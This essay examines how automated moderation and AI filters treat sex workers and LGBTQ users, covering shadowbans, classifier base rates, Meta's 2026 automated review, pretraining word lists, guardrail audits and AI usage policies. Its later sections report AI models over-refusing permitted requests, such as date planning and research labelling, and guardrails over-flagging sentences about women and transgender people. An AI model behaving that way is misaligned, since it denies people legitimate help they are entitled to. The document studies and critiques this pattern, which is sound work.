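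A platform could tell users that it has restricted them, and under which rule, without explaining how it detected the violation. It could still keep restrictions on spam secret. Harassers are the difficult case, because notice may help them evade the restriction too. A short delay before notifying accounts reported for threats might be a reasonable compromise, but it would also delay notice to a sex worker whom trolls had falsely reported.

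### The European duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether the platform used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023, and most others since February 2024. Kojah and colleagues cite the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, who reads the law as a general ban on shadowbanning, with a narrow exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

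In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) stopped showing the Dutch technology researcher Danny Mekić's account in search suggestions after he posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse images. X's system had wrongly connected the post with child exploitation. Mekić sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to explain the restriction properly. In a separate ruling, the court found that X had also violated his rights under EU data protection law.

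Evidence that the law has helped sex workers is hard to find. A platform has to give reasons only when it acts against a post for being illegal or breaking its terms. If its system ranks a post low because it predicts that few people will like it, the platform doesn't have to give any, and the user may struggle to tell which happened. An escort who sues might also have to connect her legal name with her work.

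Even a clear notice doesn't restore a user's reach. In May 2025 Instagram told the magazine Erotic Review that it had put the magazine's website on a block list for "pornographic or graphic sexual content". The magazine's director, Lucy Roeber, complains in *Sex not Seggs*, an article in It's Nice That, that this was "not a query or an investigation", only notice of a judgement already made. An escort in Berlin may learn exactly which rule she broke and still be unable to advertise on the platform.

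### Seggs

Many users try to avoid penalties by writing "seggs" for "sex", replacing letters with asterisks or swapping words for emojis. More than half of the sex workers in *Posting Into the Void* avoided specific words for fear of a shadowban, compared with about a quarter of the activists who did no sex work. One respondent believed that spelling out "sex worker" led to an instant shadowban, even in posts about sex workers' rights.

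Nobody knows how well disguised language prevents shadowbans, since people who can't confirm a shadowban also can't confirm that they have avoided one. But its drawbacks are fairly clear. Someone searching for "sex worker safety" won't find advice that calls it something else, and screen readers for blind people can garble the altered words. Disguised language may also make innocent advertisements look more suspicious to the police, who treat some insider terms as possible signs of trafficking.

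The pole dancers and other creators in the study by Kojah and colleagues spent unpaid hours on such precautions, worrying about what to post, reworking it, and comparing theories with each other. None of these efforts made their income secure. The study had only eight participants, so it can't show how typical their experience is.

People who write about health do the same. *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on a BBC story, describes a campaign group's survey of nearly 200 creators, charities and companies in women's health, 96% of whom said they had experienced some kind of restriction. The head of a cancer charity said the hashtag for vaginal cancer doesn't appear on Instagram at all. A seller of pillows for pregnant women said Meta had objected to the word "pregnancy", so she removed it from her whole website. Getting the restriction lifted took ten months of talks with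 Meta. Campaigners against censorship collected these cases, and Meta says it allows content about women's health.

Some sex workers stop posting about certain subjects. One told Blunt and colleagues about avoiding any mention of rape, or of the shared lists that warn of dangerous clients, for fear of losing their account or getting into legal trouble. Platforms' figures on removed posts don't include warnings that people decided not to post.

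## Why do automated systems flag so many people wrongly?

Automated systems flag many people wrongly mainly because the worst things they look for are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless posts than harmful ones. The mistakes also affect some people more than others, because an escort's or a drag bar's ordinary posts look more like prohibited ones than a bakery's do. Appeals could correct many of these mistakes, but Meta now also uses AI for some appeals on Facebook and Instagram.

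### From a post to a closed account

A platform can detect a suspicious post in several ways. The simplest is a word list, which people try to evade by writing "seggs" instead of "sex". For pictures, a program typically scores how likely an image is to show something such as nudity. Other systems check the account instead of the post, for example how often it posts or where its owner logs in. Users can also report each other. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do some of this work because they can compare a whole post with a written rule.

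Systems that rely on account signals, such as how often someone posts, can flag people who have posted nothing wrong. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during its national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. Almost any movement would have such rates on its busiest day. The next day, the vice president said that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

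The system then compares the score with a cut-off that the company sets. Some platforms use two cut-offs, so that the system acts alone on the highest scores and sends the middling ones to a person. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before removing content, a change that Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* discusses. He accepted that Meta would then miss more harmful material. But Meta kept searching for the most serious violations, including child exploitation, and innocent sexual posts can end up in those categories.

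The platform may then put a warning over the post, quietly demote it, remove it or close the whole account. More serious accusations tend to bring harsher sanctions. If a system mistakes a party photo for nudity, the platform may just remove the photo, but if the system mistakes it for trafficking, the owner may lose the account, with all its followers and messages.

The owner can usually appeal, and this may be the first time a person looks at the case, if anyone does. Human review isn't always much of a safeguard. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes commercial moderators who review hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, under complicated rules that often change. Moderators may also hesitate to overrule the system when they see it has already labelled a post as trafficking.

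### Looking for something rare

Suppose a site carries 1,000,000 advertisements and 1% of them, or 10,000, involve trafficking. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9,000 advertisements correctly and 49,500 wrongly. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct, although the classifier correctly leaves 95% of the harmless advertisements unflagged. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 harmless advertisements for every harmful one.

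The table compares this classifier with two others, whose figures are also invented. One wrongly flags twice as many harmless advertisements. The other has a stricter cut-off, so it wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless advertisements but catches 60% of the trafficking.

| Classifier | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Trafficking missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
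| Doubled false-positive rate | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Stricter cut-off | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% | 4,000 |

The stricter cut-off flags nearly 45,000 fewer harmless advertisements but misses 3,000 more that involve trafficking. A company that loses little by deleting a harmless advertisement has little reason to use the stricter cut-off.

The false-positive rate may be twice as high for one group as for everyone else. Suppose trans women place 100,000 of the million advertisements, and trafficking is equally common in their advertisements and in the rest. If the original classifier wrongly flags 10% of their harmless advertisements and 5% of everyone else's, they receive 9,900 wrong flags. That is 18% of all wrong flags, though they place 10% of the advertisements. Only 8% of the flags on their advertisements are correct.

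The difference grows when people post often. If each flag were independent, someone who placed ten harmless advertisements would have a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 5% rate, and a 65% chance at the 10% rate. Real mistakes aren't independent, because people reuse photos and phrases, so some people will never be wrongly flagged while others will be flagged repeatedly for the same picture and may lose their accounts.

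Published error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a leaked Meta document reporting that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on Facebook.

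Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, gave a lower estimate for the company's removals in general in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025). He wrote that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. This average includes common violations, for which a smaller share of flags would be wrong even at the same error rates, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of flags for trafficking.

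### Why the mistakes fall on the same people

A classifier can't detect consent or coercion in a photo, so it relies on features that often accompany prohibited content, such as bare skin or particular clothes and words. In a 2023 Guardian investigation, the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Gianluca Mauro tested several companies' image tools and found that the tools tended to rate photos of women as more "racy" than comparable photos of men. Microsoft's tool gave a shirtless photo of Mauro a raciness score of 22%, which rose to 97% when he put on a bra. This demonstration with one man doesn't measure error rates, but it shows how much a single item of clothing can affect a score.

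Words cause similar trouble. Techdirt's *Meta's Moderation Modifications Mean Anti-LGBTQ Speech Is Welcome* reports that Meta hid posts with any of dozens of hashtags, including #lesbian and #trans, from users with its sensitive-content filter on. The filter was on by default for teenagers. Pornography sites use many of the same words, so a program trained on those sites could easily mistake an ordinary post for pornography. Someone at Meta may instead have put the hashtags on a list by hand.

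Classifiers also learn to imitate human judgements. Developers pay people, often through online marketplaces, to label large numbers of training examples. If most labellers mark a leather harness as sexual, the classifier will too. Testing it against more labels from the same people won't reveal this bias.

In December 2018 the blogging site Tumblr banned most nudity and began using an automated filter to find it. Users soon discovered that the filter also flagged innocuous drawings and photos. In 2022 Tumblr settled with New York City's human rights commission over claims that its moderation discriminated against LGBTQ users, and agreed to have an expert look for bias in its algorithms. Later that year it allowed nudity again. Current models can take a caption or the rest of a conversation into account, so Tumblr's older filter is a poor guide to their error rates.

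But newer models may make different platforms' mistakes more alike. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a report by a European legal centre for civil society groups, warns that most platforms use ready-made language models from a few developers. Two companies that never share information could therefore make the same mistake about the same person. Some companies also share information directly, for example about accounts they have linked to child exploitation, and a wrong entry could affect the account's owner on other platforms. Either problem would harm the many sex workers who move to another platform after a ban.

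Malicious reports can cause more wrongful removals for some people than for others, even if the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. If a reviewer or program wrongly upholds one in 20 reports against harmless posts, a performer with 100 false reports will lose about five posts, while one with no reports will lose none. At Purple Slut, a Paris cabaret, the host ends each show by asking the audience to follow the performers online, because Instagram keeps suspending their accounts and people systematically report them, according to Index on Censorship.

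*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), by Haimson and colleagues, describes surveys in which political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other users did. The conservatives' posts had often broken rules against content such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender and Black users more often lost posts about their identity or about racism that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. A difference in removals can therefore reflect a difference in behaviour, in the rules or in the error rate. The surveys relied on users' own accounts of what they had posted, which can't show how often a classifier was wrong.

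### What Meta automated in 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The company said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much prohibited "adult sexual solicitation" as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower.

This would be a big improvement, though the number of people wrongly affected could fall by less than the error rate. Suppose the review teams remove 1,000 posts, of which 100 (10%) are mistakes. If the AI catches twice as many real violations, 1,800, and only 4% of its removals are mistakes, it makes 75 mistakes, so a 60% lower error rate reduces the number of mistakes by only 25%.

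Sex workers face a further problem because Meta counts a removal as correct if the post broke its rules, and an escort's advertisement breaks them even if the escort is harmless. A more accurate system will find and remove more of these advertisements, so better technology could reduce false positives and still increase over-restriction.

Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was happening too fast, with too little oversight.

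In July the New York Times reported on several people who had lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had almost a million followers when Meta accused them of fraud. A week later it rejected their appeal and told them they couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the case of Athenia Rodney, whose group JuneteenthNY lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

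Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. The 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often staff make mistakes. If they get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI gets 8.7 wrong. Meta also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are evidence against Meta's earlier automation and its appeals process, not against its newest models. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals, which shows that users are angry but doesn't measure how many bans were wrong.

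### San Francisco's leather bars

In July 2026 Instagram suspended the account of the Stud, San Francisco's oldest gay bar, just before a leather street fair that brings in much of the bar's income. The owners told Mission Local that someone had searched through the bar's old posts and reported one for "human trafficking". The post advertised a party for trans people, according to Metro Weekly (2026). Instagram also suspended the account of the neighbourhood's leather and LGBTQ cultural district over a picture of two shirtless people in puppy masks, after reports that it "may show sexual activity".

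The Stud appealed and lost. Instagram restored the account on Saturday evening, after hundreds of people had commented and a state senator and a city supervisor had complained. Meta confirmed the restoration but didn't explain the suspension. From what the owners said, malicious users seem to have started it, but a person or program at Meta still had to accept the accusation, and another had to reject the appeal.

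In late August, Meta closed the accounts of Powerhouse, another local bar (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue’s Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns*). By mid-September, the nightclub Beaux had lost its third Instagram account (Barmann, 2026, *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram*). Jimenez Larios (2026) found that month, in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine*, that some of the neighbourhood's accounts had come back within a day and others after a public outcry, but some never had.

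The same thing has happened elsewhere. In 2025 Meta twice deleted the account of Gegen, a fetish and techno party in Berlin with over 90,000 followers, for "Human Exploitation", according to Hypebot's *The digital purge of queer dance music collectives on Instagram*. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks moderation, counted more than 100 LGBTQ and sexual health accounts that Instagram suspended in April 2026, as DNA Magazine's *Sydney Sauna Lost Its Instagram… So Did 100 Other LGBTQIA+ Accounts* reports. Meta replied that most of the listed accounts were active again and that three didn't exist, according to an article on longform.social. It admitted suspending some accounts by mistake in the past.

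Nobody has counted suspensions among comparable bars for straight people, so these cases can't show how much worse Meta treats queer ones. They are better evidence about appeals. If an appeal fails and the company reverses itself after a senator complains, the appeal probably didn't include a careful review of the post. In EFF's survey of people who post about abortion, users' chances of getting an account back also seemed to drop significantly if they had no personal connection to someone at Meta (Alajaji, 2025).

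Meta can provide faster human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election in October, a court ordered it to treat both candidates equally. Meta then told the court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. An escort who loses her account has no such court order and may be reluctant to go to a newspaper.

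### TikTok and the case for automation

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them through automated detection. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the removals were correct. Even if only 1% of the automated removals were mistakes, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 1.8 million videos in three months.

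But people couldn't do this work alone. About 3,000 full-time moderators could spend 30 seconds on each removed video, but someone would first have to find those videos among everything else on TikTok. Meta faces a similar volume of abuse. In December Meta (2026) reported that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion, which means threatening to publish someone's sexual images unless they pay or send more images.

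Speed matters most for images of child abuse, because every copy that stays online can be copied again. Platforms can compare each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and block a match before anyone sees it. False positives are much rarer with this method because it only looks for known images. A system that has to judge an unfamiliar picture still faces the base-rate problem.

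Automation can also spare people from watching terrible things. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that the work involved child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. EFF, which criticizes automated moderation, agrees that it could give moderators some relief but points out that the people who train the AI models have to look at similar material. Ouazar also says that human moderators protect the public from what automated systems miss.

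### What EFF proposes

York and McSherry, who work for EFF, expect automation to stay and want companies to follow the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for fair moderation. Under one of these standards, companies should use automated processes to remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the accuracy of those processes. They also want users to have a clear and accessible way to get help.

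The confidence required to act on a flag should depend on the sanction. A classifier whose flags are correct 15% of the time is useful for choosing which advertisements a trained person should examine. At 30 seconds each, checking 58,500 flagged advertisements would take about 490 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all one million. But closing 58,500 accounts based on the same flags would be indefensible, because most of the flags are wrong.

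Companies should also have to show how accurate their decisions are. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure, because many people never appeal and a bad appeals system will uphold wrong decisions. Meta's rejection of the Stud's appeal, for instance, would have counted as correct until the senator complained. A platform could instead have independent reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen removals under each rule. If 15% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Larger samples of posts by sex workers and LGBTQ users, along with posts the platform left up, could show whether those users are subject to more mistakes.

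## Do the filters on AI models repeat the pattern?

Some filters on AI models do repeat the pattern. Word lists used to clean training data have removed a lot of harmless text about sex. Several newer safety models flag sentences about women and transgender people more often than sentences about men and cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). But nobody seems to have measured how often a current chatbot refuses a sex worker's reasonable question. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules both restrict explicit content, and Anthropic's also ban using its models to facilitate prostitution.

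### One sentence, three filters

Suppose an escort writes on a public forum, "A sex worker should ask every new client for two references." Later, a new escort asks a chatbot how to check a client. A pretraining filter, a trained refusal or a guardrail model could keep the advice from her.

Developers first filter the web pages used for pretraining. When Google researchers built C4, a collection of web pages for training models, they left out every page containing any word on a list. The list included "sex", so a forum page that mentioned "sex worker" would be left out. Other developers score pages for toxicity, compare them with Wikipedia to judge their quality, or block entire websites. Losing one page makes no noticeable difference to a model, but if a filter removes most of the pages where sex workers talk to each other, the model's information about them will come mainly from news stories,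 court reports and advertisements.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of good and bad answers, including refusals of certain requests. The model generalizes from these examples and can apply them too broadly. A model trained to refuse people who want to buy sex may also refuse an escort who asks how to avoid a violent client, or give her only a helpline number.

A guardrail model may then flag the question or the answer, and the company running the chatbot decides how to respond. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) gives examples of categories such a model may use. "Sex crimes" includes human trafficking and "lewd conduct", and "sexual content" covers nudity and explicit descriptions. A question about client references belongs in neither, but a guardrail may still put it in one. The newcomer would then probably see an error message.

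Someone who asks a chatbot for advice would at least know that she got no answer, but the escort who wrote the advice will never learn that a company left her page out, and she has nowhere to appeal. The escort may not mind, since police and violent clients could also get her advice from a chatbot.

### What word lists removed

The list behind C4 began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A search engine doesn't need to suggest "sex", but a model that answers health questions needs pages containing the word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used software to sort a random 100,000 of the pages the list had excluded into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

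The list excluded pages with words for sexual orientation more often than pages with words for race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of excluded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages with these words were offensive or sexual, so the list did catch much of what its users wanted to remove. It also removed 42% of the pages that were probably in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in what the study calls White-aligned English.

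Dodge and colleagues tested terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not for sex work. The effect on sex work is still easy to infer, because a filter that removes every page containing "sex" also removes every page containing "sex worker". Pages that used another word for the same people were more likely to be kept, so the filter disproportionately removed pages using the term that sex workers' own organisations use.

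Developers have also tried to make models less offensive after pretraining, with similar side effects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four such methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

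All four methods relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Abusive comments often mention minorities, so the methods treated the mention itself as a sign of abuse. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so its figures are a poor guide to current models, but a larger model can learn the same false association from the same labels.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% for every group. Two quality filters, which compared pages with Wikipedia or with pages popular on Reddit, removed between 11% and 45%, and affected men more than women. Nobody seems to have tried these filters on sex workers' forums. Threads full of slang are very unlike Wikipedia,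 so a quality filter could easily remove more of them than a list of sexual words does.

Outsiders mostly can't tell which filters the leading models use. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found no description of such filtering for GPT-4, Claude or Grok-2. In its report on Gemini, Google wrote only that it removed harmful content "based on our policies".

### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were the C4 word list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive text, DOLMA and HateBERT. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers released with a safety benchmark. The team searched for words that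 indicate gender or nationality and compared how often each system flagged the sentences containing them. The largest differences by gender came from the word list and the guardrails:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
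| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The other systems follow this pattern less closely. Hatebase and DOLMA flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people no more often than mentions of men. The paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups therefore goes too far. The percentages for Qwen3Guard also count sentences as unsafe if it labelled them "controversial", a middle label for sentences whose safety depends on context.

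The rates in the table come from 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't show how often guardrails flag ordinary text. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails labelled only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe.

Choosing sentences this way can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and the word list flags ten from each. Other filters flag ten more about cisgender people but three more about transgender people. Of the sentences flagged by any filter, the word list then flags 50% of those about cisgender people (10 of 20) and 77% of those about transgender people (10 of 13), although it flags the same number about each group. Guardrails could show a similar gap if they reacted more strongly to sexual words than to insults. There is no proof that this happened,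 but the published figures can't rule it out.

The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If each sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77.3%. Either some unflagged sentences were included in the calculation or the researchers used different cut-offs at different stages.

Pornography sites often use words for transgender people, so more of those sentences may really have been pornographic. A fairer comparison would match sentences by subject, such as medical articles with medical articles. The margins of error for these rates were also calculated as if each sentence were independent, though many came from the same page. Ibrahim and Girmay used TikTok views to show how misleading that assumption can be. A few pages of repetitive sexual text may explain the audit's strangest result, that the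 word list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%.

Stranisci and colleagues also found that the guardrails' decisions partly matched the word list's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the list was about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 for Llama-Guard. The newer systems might still react mainly to particular words, but the overlap doesn't establish this, because a model with a category for sexual content should often agree with a list of sexual words even if it takes full account of context.

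### What two readers would have kept

Two undergraduate linguistics interns read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged.

This doesn't mean that nine in ten flags are wrong. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, where mistakes are probably more common. The interns agreed with each other 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because they kept most sentences. They were also judging what to keep in training data, and someone might keep an escort's advertisement there but still not want a chatbot to write one for a 15-year-old.

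The researchers grouped the interns' reasons for removing or keeping sentences. The most common reason for removal, given for 41 sentences, was the "sexualised commodification" of sex workers. The interns marked 22 sentences to keep because sex workers should remain visible. One sentence they marked for removal promoted webcam shows with sex toys. One they marked to keep reads, "Our call girls in Hyderabad are professional, attractive and provide exceptional service." None of the filters flagged either sentence, while all three guardrails flagged both.

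I can't find a principle that separates the two, since both are advertisements. The second says "our", so it seems to be an agency's, which makes it a doubtful example of sex workers being visible. Melanie Thompson's exploiter wrote her Backpage advertisements, and a model trained on them would learn how he wanted buyers to see her. But a model that has never seen an ordinary escort advertisement may be worse at recognising a suspicious one. Reasonable people will disagree about such text, so counting every flag on it as an error is misleading.

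The interns' comments were uneven too. One described another escort's advertisement as "aiding prostitution and sexualization on a racial base", though the sentence quoted from the advertisement doesn't mention race. A panel that included escorts and trafficking survivors might have disagreed just as much, but its members would have known more about who writes these advertisements.

The forum advice about references is a clearer case. A word list that removes the advice for containing "sex" but keeps the Hyderabad advertisement gets both decisions wrong.

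### How often do chatbots refuse?

Over-refusal tests use harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a program on a computer. The results vary a lot between models. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that accept audio, found that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of its requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The requests are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should see far fewer refusals.

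In that test, every model refused less often on average when the request included a written explanation of the background. Deciding whether to explain is harder for an escort, because saying that she is an escort makes her question clearer but may itself trigger the refusal.

A wrong refusal could do the most direct harm in sexual health. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants sometimes preferred chatbots to health professionals for sexual and reproductive questions, and frequently made health decisions based only on the answers. According to the study, it is also unclear how AI companies' rules classify abortion where it is a crime. Sex workers face the same uncertainty, because the law on their work also varies by place.

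There is little data on how often models refuse to discuss these subjects. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had several models answer a survey about abortion as 627 fictional people. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, refused outright, in 8% to 10% of cases. But it refused for 61% of the people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. Some of its refusals mentioned protecting a minor, so it may have treated a lack of schooling as a sign of youth.

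*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared four models on 20 romantic or sexual role-play requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including one about planning a date. GPT-4o answered the milder requests and refused the most explicit ones. Newer models have replaced both, and results for role-play may not apply to requests for advice.

Refusals can also hinder research. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes using language models to label themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, many of which touched on sex. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. The models often refused passages about sexual activity, so the analysis left out part of the original study's subject. Anyone using the same models to analyse interviews with escorts would probably have similar trouble.

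*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models refused to answer survey questions about LGBTQ people 42% of the time, the highest rate for any sensitive topic it tested. The rate for gender equality was 22%. But some of the questions were about moral opinions, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, and a developer may sensibly prefer that a model not give its opinion on those.

None of these figures is specific to drug harm reduction or legal questions, which an escort may also need advice about but not want to raise with the police or a doctor.

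### A test with sex workers' own questions

No published test appears to use questions that sex workers would ask. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, comes closest in subject. Its scenarios include blocking webcam shows in places that ban paid adult content, and helping moderators distinguish consensual sexting from exploitation. These are tasks for a platform's staff, whereas an escort is more likely to ask how to confirm a client's identity, what to do if a condom breaks, or whether she may legally share a flat with a colleague.

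A better test would start with questions written by sex workers and trafficking survivors, and pair each with a question that keeps the risk but changes the job. An estate agent, like an escort, may want to check a stranger before meeting him alone in an empty flat. If a model helps the estate agent and refuses the escort, her job must be the reason. If the model refused 15% of the escorts' questions and 5% of the estate agents' across 200 such pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be five or six percentage points.

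The test should also include requests that a model ought to refuse, such as how to hide a girl's age in an advertisement or stop a woman from leaving, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. The researchers should state which rule the model ought to follow for each question. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, criticises existing benchmarks for relying on vague notions of harm instead.

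A test should measure the quality of a model's answers as well as count its refusals. A nurse should check the health answers and a lawyer the legal ones, since a confidently stated mistake about HIV prevention is worse than a refusal. Running every question with and without the guardrail would show whether the guardrail or the model itself had blocked it. Gaps in the training data are one possible cause of wrong answers.

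### What the companies allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its models to "engage in or facilitate human trafficking or prostitution". The rule appears under a heading about illegal activity, so Anthropic may not intend it to cover a licensed brothel in Nevada. But it has no exception for places where prostitution is legal, whereas the rule on drugs applies only to people who make or sell them illegally. An earlier Anthropic policy was a little clearer because it referred to "illegal services such as human trafficking or prostitution".

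"Facilitate" is as vague in Anthropic's policy as it was in FOSTA. Anthropic doesn't define the word, and the D.C. Circuit's narrow reading applies only to the statute. But the policy states that it doesn't exclude any industry as such, so an escort can presumably ask Claude for help with her accounts, and perhaps with screening.

Anthropic also bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes, and erotic chats. The list has no exception for adult performers, so a webcam performer can't use Claude to write an explicit script for a legal show. The policy gives no reason for this ban beyond its general aim of preventing real-world harm while allowing beneficial uses.

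Legal and medical questions fall under other rules. If a sex workers' charity built a chatbot on Claude to advise people on their own legal position or treatment, a qualified person would have to review the advice before it reached them. General information about a law or a disease is exempt. The review would protect people from bad advice, but a small charity might not be able to afford a reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic safeguards may block requests that break no rule, and it offers some users adjusted safeguards through two named programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

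The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, is more permissive about sexual content (OpenAI, 2025). It prohibits erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. If someone requests a steamy story about sex on a train, the model should write one without explicit detail. If someone asks what happens during intercourse, the model should explain it, and a refusal is one of the document's examples of a violation of these rules.

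The erotica rule doesn't mention sex work. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an older policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E that banned images of "sexual services" along with nudity. The policy also banned images about preventing or treating disease, so a safer-sex poster for escorts could have broken two rules.

The Model Spec's privacy rule can affect escorts' screening of clients more than the rule on erotica does. The privacy rule bars models from giving out private information about people, so a model that follows it should refuse to give out a client's home address to an escort, or an escort's to a client.

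OpenAI has changed its position on erotica more than once. Fortune (2025) reports that the company relaxed its rules in February 2025, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism". In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica to verified adults. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others criticized the plan. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025).

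The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an adult mode in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected. The concerns were that an erotic chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. NDTV reports that OpenAI wants long-term research on the effects of explicit material first. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

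xAI has taken a looser approach. TechSpot describes its chatbot Grok as known for a "Spicy" mode and less strict guardrails. But looser rules on sexual content don't necessarily benefit sex workers, since people also used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children.

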